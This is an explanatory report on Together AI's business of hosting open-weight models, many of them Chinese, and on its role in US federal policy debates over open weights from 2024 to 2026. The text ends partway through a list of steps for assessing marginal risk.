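# Together AI's policy advocacy for open-weight models in the United States

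## What Together AI does and what open weights are

Together AI is a San Francisco cloud company that runs AI models on its chips and charges other businesses to use them. Most of the models come from other developers, many of them Chinese, who published them for anyone to download. The company also sells tools and hardware for adapting models or training new ones. Officials in Washington have debated for several years whether to restrict the publication of downloadable models. Together AI has taken part in that debate, most visibly through a joint industry letter in July 2026.

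### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. During training, a developer shows the model a great deal of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction.

Hy4, a model from the Chinese internet company Tencent, shows how large a model's weights can be. *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) reports that the preview version, published in August 2026, has 770 billion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights) and is a 1.56-terabyte download. That size is consistent with storing each parameter in two bytes, which would take 1.54 terabytes.

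Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's, and the weights stay on the company's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 on November 4 and promised to release its weights in the following days. Hy4 became an open-weight model on November 20, when Tencent released the weights under a license that TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) identified as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. Tencent also provided instructions for running the model and resources for fine-tuning it.

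A user who has the weights can run the model on machines of their choosing, so no outside company sees the questions or the answers. A downloaded copy also keeps working as before, whereas the developer of a closed model may withdraw it, alter it or raise its price, and customers have to accept the change. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

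Open weights also let users modify a model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own support conversations, so that it does one job better. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they choose which models customers may tune and by what methods. Someone with the weights can change any number in the file. They can also compress the model by storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per number instead of two, Hy4 would shrink to roughly 0.4 terabytes and need far less hardware to run.

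Users can also alter an open-weight model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. *Together AI* (Zhou, 2024), a profile of the company for investors, lists among the business risks that attackers can download a model and disable its safety features. How much that matters depends on how much more harm attackers could do than they could have done anyway, a difference known in policy debates as marginal risk.

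Marginal risk is the risk that releasing weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology make possible. If a scammer can already get a convincing scam email from a closed chatbot, or copy one off the web, an open-weight model that writes equally convincing ones adds almost no marginal risk.

When used carefully, "open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". An open-source model comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study how the developer made it and to rebuild it. Weights alone do not allow that. Someone who downloads them can observe what the model does but cannot look up what it learned from. Together AI has done some work on open training data. In 2023, as Zhou notes, it released RedPajama, a public dataset for training models, and a second version with more than 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

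In its marketing, though, the company uses "open-source" and "open-weight" almost interchangeably. Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) uses "open-source" in its title but later praises "open-weights models" such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Journalists also use the terms this way. In most statements about Together AI, then, "open-source" is best read as "open-weight" unless the speaker mentions data or code.

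### The company

Zhou writes that four people founded Together AI in June 2022: Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive; Ce Zhang, the chief technology officer; Percy Liang; and Chris Ré. The company's staff page, *Building the AI Native Cloud*, lists a fifth founder, Tri Dao, with the title "Founder & Chief Scientist". Dao is known for FlashAttention, a method for making models run faster that is now a core part of the company's product.

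Prakash came from industry. He had written an open-source spam filter, started an anti-spam company around it, and sold a social media search firm to Apple in 2013 for more than $200 million. The other founders were academics. Liang and Ré are Stanford professors, and what they have written or signed as professors does not necessarily represent the company's position.

Investors valued the company at about $500 million in November 2023 and at $1.25 billion the following March, according to Zhou. On July 1, 2026, it announced a new round of $800 million, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it, gave the resulting valuation as $8.3 billion. Both the law firm and the company name Aramco Ventures, an investment arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, as the lead or first-listed investor. The chipmaker Nvidia also took part. The new investors separately committed to finance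 more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Prosperity7 Ventures, also part of Aramco, led the funding round. It puts Together AI's total funding at $1.3 billion and its annualized revenue at $1.2 billion. One investor told the Times that the company was heading for a stock market listing.

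### Earning money from a model someone else trained

Few organizations own the hardware to run a model of Hy4's size, and fewer still can run it efficiently. That is the opening for an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access to the output. ("Inference" is the industry's word for running a trained model, as opposed to training it.)

Together AI earns money by charging customers to use models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, paid to train the model and released the weights. Together AI put a copy on its servers, with the weights compressed to a four-bit format, and opened it to customers in the first week of November 2026. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the price as $2 per million tokens that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model generates. Summarizing a 10,000-token report in 1,000 tokens therefore costs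 three cents, two for the input and one for the output. A business that automates its customer service may make millions of such requests a month.

Together AI has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers out of that income. It buys some of the chips and rents the rest. It does not have to recover the cost of training the model. It also owes the developer no royalty under a license like Apache 2.0, though other licenses can set conditions on commercial hosting.

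The drawback is that anyone else may host the same file. Among Together AI's competitors, Baseten raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $13 billion, and Cerebras went public in May. Hosts therefore have to compete on price, speed and reliability, which explains why Together AI employs the inventor of FlashAttention.

Together AI also handles large volumes at low prices. In July 2026 Prakash said the company was serving more than 400 trillion tokens a month, up from 30 billion nine months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). Revenue of $1.2 billion a year, or $100 million a month, works out to about 25 cents per million tokens. The true average must be lower, since part of the revenue comes from renting out hardware. The estimate is rough because the revenue and token figures may not cover exactly the same months.

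Paying by the token suits customers whose demand varies. Others reserve hardware for themselves, which Together AI's *Pricing* lists at a per-minute rate regardless of how many requests they send. Jobs that can wait cost half as much on some models. Together AI charges for fine-tuning per million tokens processed, according to its listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Since October 2026, customers have also been able to write their own training procedure and run it on Together AI's chips, paying by the minute. They can retrain all of the weights or, more cheaply, train a small add-on that adjusts the model's behavior. A company can sell fine-tuning or custom training only for models whose weights it has.

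A customer who uses a hosted open-weight model gives up one of the advantages described earlier, because their prompts go to the host, where they could leak. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers of a leak involving some of the prompts they submitted in June and July 2026.

### The models it hosts

Chinese developers supply most of the language models on Together AI's shared service. Together AI's *Available models* catalog listed 20 chat models in October 2026, and 14 came from China: six from Alibaba's Qwen family, three each from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and one each from Moonshot and MiniMax. Most of the rest came from American developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. The list changes quickly. By November 20, Together AI had announced that its service offered Tencent's Hy4, and in the preceding weeks it had added large American models from Meta and the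 startup Reflection.

| Model | Developer | Country | Price per million tokens, in / out |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | $2.00 / $10.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | $1.40 / $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | $0.30 / $1.20 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | China | $0.15 / $0.60 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | US | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | US | $0.40 / $1.20 |
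| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | US | $0.15 / $0.60 |

*A selection of open-weight models on Together AI's shared service, with prices from October and November 2026.*

Chinese models on Together AI's service can run outside China. In October 2026 the company began to offer processing that stays inside the United States, for 25% more than the normal rate. All seven models on the initial list came from Chinese developers. American customers can thus use a Chinese company's weights without sending that company any data, which would be impossible if the developer had not released the weights. Running a model in the United States does not reveal what the developer may have trained into it.

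Together AI's business relies mainly on open-weight models, but the company also works with closed ones. It resells closed image generators from Google and OpenAI and passes those companies' charges on to customers. Together Link, its tool for programmers, can send the hardest requests to Anthropic's closed Claude Opus if the user has an Anthropic account.

### How regulation would reach its revenue

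If the government restricted the release of weights, for instance by requiring a license to publish a model above a certain capability, Together AI could keep running the models it already had. But those models would become outdated, and customers in this market switch to newer ones quickly. On October 22, 2026, the company dropped two models from its shared service and pointed users to newer replacements. One was a DeepSeek version whose name carries the date July 31, less than three months earlier. A host that could not get new weights would soon be offering old models in competition with the latest closed ones. An American rule would not bind foreign developers, such as those in Beijing, so its effect would also depend on whether American companies could still use the models those developers published.

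A rule on hosting would affect Together AI sooner. If Congress barred American companies from serving Chinese models, the company would lose 14 of the 20 chat models in its October catalog at once. If the law instead required hosts to vet their customers, or held hosts responsible for what customers did with a model after tuning it, Together AI could keep its catalog but would face new costs and legal risks. Rivals that host the same models in the United States would face these costs and risks too.

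The number of models Together AI hosts doesn't show where its revenue comes from, since customers may send most of their traffic to two or three of them. Its chip rental business also depends less on open weights, because customers can use the chips to train private models. Even so, the company's main product is access to weights that other developers gave away, so it has a direct commercial interest in developers remaining free to release weights and in remaining free to host them itself.

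## Together AI's record in federal policy, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, federal officials have considered rules on releasing model weights and, later, on hosting Chinese models. They held two public consultations that covered open models, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Together AI has no known filing in either, so its position in those years is unclear. In April 2026, the company joined a federal science program, and that summer it signed an industry letter opposing early restrictions on open models.

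### The 2024 inquiry into open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The definition included models whose developers had added safeguards.

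The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department. It published nine questions, most with several parts, in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, with replies due March 27. NTIA asked how to define "widely available", and whether the definition should depend on a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, how the risks of the two compare, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. Another question was whether the amount of computation used to make a model is a useful trigger for regulation.

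In part of its seventh question, NTIA asked whether hosting services should carry models that fall short of safety standards, and who should write those standards. Its examples were Hugging Face and GitHub, where people download files. Together AI mostly runs models and sells the output, but a safety standard for hosts could easily have covered that too.

NTIA received 332 comments and drew on them for its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The commenters included several companies with a stake in open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face, Databricks and Stability AI. They disagreed about the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Stability AI argued that the lag was shrinking. It said an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Meta's Llama 2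 had rivaled GPT-3.5 after about eight. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate of the lag.

OpenAI told NTIA that openness can make misuse harder to stop. It had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using its models, and it said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, published a response urging NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA used that approach in its report.

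The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to watch for danger and prepare to act. Officials would first collect evidence by funding research and, if appropriate, requiring audits and disclosures. They would then evaluate it against set benchmarks, including measures of the capability lag. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the lag is roughly the time officials have before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Finally, they would act on the results, possibly by restricting access to some models.

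NTIA acknowledged that under this plan, without better research and monitoring, evidence justifying a restriction might emerge only after a developer had released the model, when nobody could recall the weights. Still, the 2024 outcome suited a company like Together AI because developers remained free to publish weights and the agency did not recommend any immediate limit on them.

### The AI Action Plan

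In early 2025 the Trump administration opened a second, much broader consultation, asking for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, particularly on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Responses were due by March 15. The White House later published more than 10,000 of them, and many respondents praised open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025).

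In its response, the AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that supports open models, asked the government not to put export controls on these models and to stop agencies from favoring proprietary ones when they buy AI. It also wanted Congress to make permanent a national program that gives researchers computing power and data. The coalition said the response did not necessarily reflect the views of any particular member.

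Together AI co-founder Percy Liang directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which joined other Stanford groups in a separate submission. The first of its four priorities was to promote open innovation as an advantage for American competitiveness (Stanford HAI, 2025). Because the submission was academic, it is weak evidence of what Together AI itself wanted from the plan.

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, including a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It left developers to decide whether to release their weights but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. One proposal was to make it easier for startups and academics to get large-scale computing.

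Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a newsletter commentary, described the passage as a shift in federal policy. Biden's order had barely addressed open models, beyond including them in testing requirements for very large models. NTIA's report had been much more favorable to them, but the agency had limited power to set the agenda. Now the White House itself was endorsing open weights. However, the plan was a statement of policy, and Congress or a later administration could depart from it.

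### The Genesis Mission

Together AI's first known step in federal policy was to join the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The program applies AI to scientific research and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy runs it and contributes its 17 national laboratories, which have some of the country's most powerful supercomputers. In December, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). On February 9, 2026, it launched a consortium to bring in companies and universities (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

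Together AI (2026) announced on April 27 that it had joined the mission. It offered researchers its service for running models and its library of open-weight models. Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive, called the mission "exactly the kind of national effort that open-source AI was built for" and argued that science moves fastest when researchers can inspect the models they use, adapt them to their field and run them at scale.

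The announcement was partly marketing, but it also had a policy aim. Together AI said its involvement promoted open source on the Genesis platform, and that it wanted to keep the national research community from getting locked into proprietary systems. The AI Alliance had made a similar point about government purchasing a year earlier. A laboratory that took Together AI's advice might also become its customer.

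How much Together AI contributed is unclear. In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put partners' total commitments at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and cash. The consortium then had 41 members from industry, nonprofits and philanthropy. The department did not break the total down by member, and Together AI's announcement gave no figure.

### Kimi K3 and the pressure to restrict Chinese models

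In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI drew attention in Washington with Kimi K3, a new open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Tencent's Hy4. Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 did not match the best closed models overall, but it was close enough, and low-priced enough, to alarm people who had assumed that Chinese models were far behind.

Some officials had wanted to limit Chinese models well before that. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, a report that relies largely on unnamed sources, described four earlier efforts:

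- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which American companies may not export without a license.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
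- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived the idea of a ban.

The hosting order would have affected Together AI most directly. The company would have had to guarantee the security of each Chinese model it hosts or drop it. A host can secure its own servers, but proving that a model contains no hidden behavior from its training is much harder. Liability would also have been a cost. Together AI has had at least one security failure, the leak of customer prompts from June and July 2026. The leak's effect under such an order would have depended on the order's wording and on which models were involved.

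An Entity List designation might have had less effect than Axios suggested. Axios wrote that it would effectively cut off American access without a license, but Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, and Together AI sells access to its GLM-5.3 model. Downloading published weights does not export anything to the developer. A listing could still scare customers away, and would complicate direct dealings between a host and the developer.

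One of Axios' sources expected slower methods than a ban, such as rules on government purchasing, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, blamed the leading closed developers, who he said wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Another source, whom Axios did not identify, said that every three to five months those companies or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open models. Both accusations come from one side of a policy fight.

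### The July letter

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). The first version has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Together AI did not sign that version, although Nvidia is one of its investors.

The list grew to 32 signatories that same day, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The additions included OpenAI, which had warned NTIA two years earlier about losing the ability to stop hackers. OpenAI now publishes some open-weight models alongside its closed ones. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

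Together AI is on the longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Amazon, Google and several companies that compete with Together AI to run open models, including Baseten, Fireworks AI and Groq. Anthropic is not on the list. The letter's arguments and requests had not changed since other companies published the first version. Together AI's signature shows that it agreed with the letter, but there is no sign that it helped write it.

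The signatories make a general case that open weights help competition, customer control and security. They then ask policymakers for four main things.

They want the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, but they do not name a program or a sum. Together AI rents out chips, so it could gain if public money helped more people rent them.

The signatories ask for investment in datasets, software tools and model evaluation methods that many developers can use. Together AI's RedPajama is one such dataset. Public assets like these would lower the cost of training new American models, which Together AI could then host.

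The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models that would weaken competition or push innovation overseas. They do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature, beyond preferring protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That would be a demanding standard for open weights because, as NTIA had pointed out, the harm might become clear only after release.

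The signatories argue that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common and legitimate technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. They accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a real concern, but they want narrow legal and commercial remedies. The White House had made a similar distinction in an April memorandum, as EconoTimes noted. It called legitimate distillation important but accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The dispute matters to American companies that host Chinese models because officials could use accusations of theft to justify action against those models.

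The letter does not mention China, although it appeared during an argument about Chinese models, and it does not discuss liability for hosts. Its request to avoid premature restrictions on open models could cover both, but a signatory could also support it while accepting tight limits on Chinese developers. Together AI's signature therefore doesn't establish its position on the measure that would hurt it most.

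The signatories also had no general federal licensing rule to oppose. An executive order of June 2 had directed agencies to develop a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models and stated that the relevant section did not authorize mandatory licensing. The letter was mainly an attempt to prevent future restrictions.

### What has happened since August

By mid-October, the administration had neither imposed a broad ban on Chinese models nor added any Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite. But in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese AI developers, reviving in some form an idea that officials had earlier dropped.

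The Commerce Department issued a major rule on chips in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule would affect Together AI if it rented large amounts of hardware to such companies, which is a different activity from running a Chinese model for American customers.

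Congress has focused on government use. In October two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern". Zhou points out that the bill would also cover software built on those models. A company that built a product on a Chinese model hosted by Together AI could therefore become unable to sell it to the government. Together AI could then lose that company's business, even if Together AI itself had no federal contracts.

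The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Those five made every Chinese chat model in Together AI's October catalog. The provision also covers models derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, compression or distillation. As of mid-October, neither measure had become law. If agencies could no longer use Chinese models, Together AI would probably have to serve federal customers, perhaps including the Genesis laboratories, from the much smaller American part of its catalog.

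Congress also advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill fits parts of the July letter, and a hosting company can sell American models as easily as Chinese ones if customers want them.

Two House committees went further on November 20, when they published the results of an investigation begun in April. In a foreword to the report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American phone networks. They argued that the models would be harder to trace than the equipment because companies can adapt and rename them. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere,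 which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb told the committees that it ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduced the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Together AI sells much the same protection, but the committees' other concerns, about dependence on Chinese developers and the behavior of the models, apply wherever the servers are.

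*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", essentially a list of the AI components inside a product. This would show buyers when a service relied on a Chinese model, which is often hard to tell now.

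These proposals would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models, and Together AI has continued to expand its business in Chinese models. In *Together Link*, it advertises Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to programmers as a way to cut their spending on models by more than half. It also hosts Hy4 from Tencent, another of the ten developers in the Senate bill.

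## Together AI's case for open weights

Together AI's leaders have argued for open weights mostly to customers, in blog posts, interviews and announcements. They say that open models help science, cut costs and give buyers more control. The claim that openness makes AI safer comes from the July 2026 letter the company signed. Co-founder Percy Liang helped write an academic argument at Stanford that is more cautious than the company's or the letter's.

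### Research

When Together AI joined the Genesis Mission, Prakash argued that scientists make the fastest progress with models they can inspect, adapt and run at scale. A closed service normally returns only the model's answers. With the weights, a researcher can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and see how that affects the answer.

Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment, because nobody can withdraw their copy of the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that closed developers regularly retire models, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce. Safety filters can also get in the way of research. The paper cites a team that used models without filters to simulate human behavior, including toxic speech.

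The company's best evidence is RedPajama, its public training dataset. In 2023, Meta described the training data for its LLaMA models but didn't release it. Ce Zhang, Together AI's chief technology officer, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Building an open AI company* that his team followed Meta's description as closely as it could and published the result so that others could learn from its mistakes.

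*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version of the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some code, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. The second version has more than 100 trillion tokens of raw web text in five languages. Together AI often cites 30 trillion, which is what remains after filtering and removing duplicates. For about half of the raw text, the team also published 46 measures of quality, so that users could choose their own filters. Other organizations have used RedPajama data to train models, including Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The chipmaker Cerebras cleaned up the first version and released it as SlimPajama.

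The team also trained models on the first version, using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, one of the national laboratories now in the Genesis Mission. The 3-billion-parameter model beat open models of similar size, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's equivalent on a standard set of tests. Weber and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the laboratory's older chips, which did not support the number format developers now prefer for training, and from details missing in Meta's description of its data. If they were right about the missing details, a written description of training data is a poor substitute for the data.

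That argument supports open data more than open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models do not commonly release their training data. Without it, researchers cannot trace a model's bias to its source or check whether the model saw the test questions in advance. Publishing data carries legal risk. The RedPajama team, for example, took down one collection of books over copyright.

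### Competition and cost

Together AI's *The Frontier is Open* (2025), a blog post by one of its executives, sets out the company's argument about competition. Browsers, operating systems and databases all moved toward open source, and the executive expected AI to follow faster because developers build models from published research and public data. The executive also argued that a customer who relies on one closed lab is betting on the people who work there, while open developers can build on each other's ideas.

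As examples, the executive said that Meta's Llama 3 had cut industry prices by 80%, that DeepSeek's R1 had made large gains in efficiency, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 was the first model designed for "hybrid reasoning", meaning it could either answer at once or work through a problem first. The post gives no source for the 80% figure, and the claim about Qwen3 is doubtful, since Anthropic had released a hybrid model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two months earlier. The executive conceded that closed models still led in reasoning and in handling images and other media.

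In the version of the July letter that Microsoft published, the signatories argue more broadly that open weights create competition in cloud services, chips and applications as well as among model developers, and that this stops the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. Kapoor and colleagues agree about applications, but they think open models are unlikely to reduce a few companies' dominance of computing and specialized chips.

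In his 2026 interviews, Prakash talked mainly about price. He told SiliconANGLE that closed models cost Together AI's customers six to 60 times as much as open ones. He gave no breakdown, and he was speaking at a Paris conference that Together AI sponsored at the "diamond" level, according to the company's *RAISE Summit* page. Ashwin Sreenivas, co-founder of the customer-service startup Decagon, gave a more specific estimate. He told The Star that some of Decagon's work had become five to seven times cheaper after it switched to Together AI. Decagon kept closed models for some of its other work.

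A cheap model saves money only if it succeeds often enough. A simple way to compare two models is by the average cost of a solved task, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate.

At November 2026 list prices, an attempt at a programming task that uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $3 on Kimi K3.1 Pro ($2 for input and $1 for output). The same attempt costs $6 on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which charges twice as much per token. If Opus solves 80% of the tasks, each solved task costs $7.50 ($6 ÷ 0.8). Kimi is then cheaper per solved task only if it solves more than 40% of them ($3 ÷ $7.50). A 25% surcharge on Kimi to keep processing in the United States would raise that threshold to 50%.

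The two models might use different numbers of tokens. If Kimi used twice as many as Opus, an attempt with either model would cost the same, and Kimi would save money only if it succeeded more often.

Measured results are available for some slightly older models. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) analyzes public records of a test in which each model attempted 113 programming tasks four times. The company's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026) compares GLM-5.3 with a smaller open model.

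| | GLM-5.3 (open) | GLM-5.3 Flash (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cost per attempt | $3.99 | $0.24 | $8.37 |
| Success rate | 69.0% | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Cost per solved task | $5.78 | $0.38 | $11.51 |

*Costs and success rates from August 2026. The last row is the first divided by the second.*

OpenAI's Sol cost about twice as much per solved task as GLM-5.3, well short of the sixfold minimum difference Prakash gave. GLM-5.3 would have remained cheaper unless its success rate had fallen to about 35%, roughly half of what it achieved. Together AI found a cost gap of a little under threefold between Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Only the small Flash model, about 30 times cheaper than Sol per solved task, falls within Prakash's range.

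These calculations hold only if the customer detects every failure and can retry at no extra cost. Programmers often can, by running automated tests on the result. If a person has to check each attempt, the cost of their time soon matters more than the cost of tokens. At about $78 of labor per attempt, GLM-5.3 and Sol would cost the same per solved task, and above that Sol would be cheaper because it fails less often. GLM-5.3 was also slower, averaging 35 minutes per attempt compared with Sol's 19.

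GLM-5.3 solved 87.6% of tasks within four tries, slightly more than Sol's 85.8%. It would have solved 99% if every attempt had an independent 69% chance of success, but it failed some tasks every time. Together AI recommends trying GLM-5.3 first and sending only the failures to Sol. It estimates that this would solve 85.9% of tasks at $6.61 each. On this evidence, many customers would do best with both kinds of model.

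Open models do worse on some harder work. Snorkel AI (2026) found that no open model ranked in the top eight on a more demanding programming test. The best two open models, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3, solved 21.1% and 20.2% of tasks. Both still beat Claude Opus 4.7, an older closed model, at a much lower cost.

### Customer control

Prakash told Latent Space that he and his co-founders set out in 2022 to build a platform for "open-source, independent, user-owned AI systems". He also said that the five most popular models on the service at the time were probably all fine-tuned versions of open models, so customers were already using the freedom to adapt them.

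A fine-tuned model can hold much of what a company knows, such as how its best staff answer difficult customers. A company that has the weights keeps that knowledge whatever the original developer does, and can run the model anywhere. In 2025, Together AI suggested running models on a robot or in a data center with no outside connection. Prakash described such fine-tuned models to SiliconANGLE as part of a customer's intellectual property.

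He also said businesses worry about sending their internal processes to closed developers, which could give competitors a blueprint. With open models, he said, they are not sharing data "with a company that trains models", although customers of Together AI's hosted service do share data with Together AI.

The company also promotes open models as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier. Prakash said that customers are building "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, so that they can replace the model at almost no cost. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* says that customers can swap in a new open model in minutes. A well-designed harness can also switch between closed models, so this benefit does not depend on open weights.

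Open weights let customers move the same model to another host. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at half Together AI's price, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price. Customers who have fine-tuned a model can take that version with them if they have its weights. Switching to a different model is harder because they would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

These are mostly reasons to become a Together AI customer, but the company used one of them as a policy argument when it joined the Genesis Mission and warned of lock-in.

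### Safety

The July letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to safe AI.

The signatories mainly argue that many outside testers will find flaws that a developer's own staff miss. People with the weights can run as many tests as they can afford, without the developer cutting them off, and can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a bug. Users benefit only if someone fixes the flaw and they switch to the fixed version.

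The signatories also argue that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. A security team could have such a model attack a copy of its network, then repair the weaknesses the model found. Open weights are especially useful to teams that cannot send details of their systems to an outside company. The argument is weaker where a closed developer gives trusted defenders access to its best models, since those defenders then have the capability without a public release.

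Finally, the signatories warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. If most banks relied on the same two models, one breach or hidden fault could affect nearly all of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues had made a similar point earlier, citing Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used computer chips that created security risks around the world. Open weights reduce this danger only if users choose different models, and many may choose the same popular one.

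Together AI endorsed all of this by signing the letter, but its own main statements leave out the safety claims. *The Frontier is Open* contains no safety argument, and Prakash spoke about cost and control in his July interviews. His remark about seeing inside models comes closest to one, but he was explaining how to speed up science. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had shepherded the letter. Together AI's signature was one of more than 200, so it is weak evidence of how much the company's leaders care about the letter's safety arguments.

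### Percy Liang and the marginal-risk argument

Liang co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which has 25 authors and appeared on February 27, 2024, the day after NTIA opened its inquiry into open weights. The paper lists only Stanford as his affiliation and states that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers. The RedPajama paper lists him under both Together AI and Stanford.

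The researchers argue that a list of harmful things an open model can do is not enough to show that releasing it is dangerous. What matters is the marginal risk. They propose six steps for assessing it, which they apply to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security holes in other software:

1. Identify the threat. The attackers might be individual hackers, small groups or governments, looking for holes they can exploit.
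2. Assess the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for this, and they need to find only one hole, while defenders have to protect against all of them.
3. Assess the existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that one hole does not expose everything. They also scan their own software and pay outsiders to report bugs.
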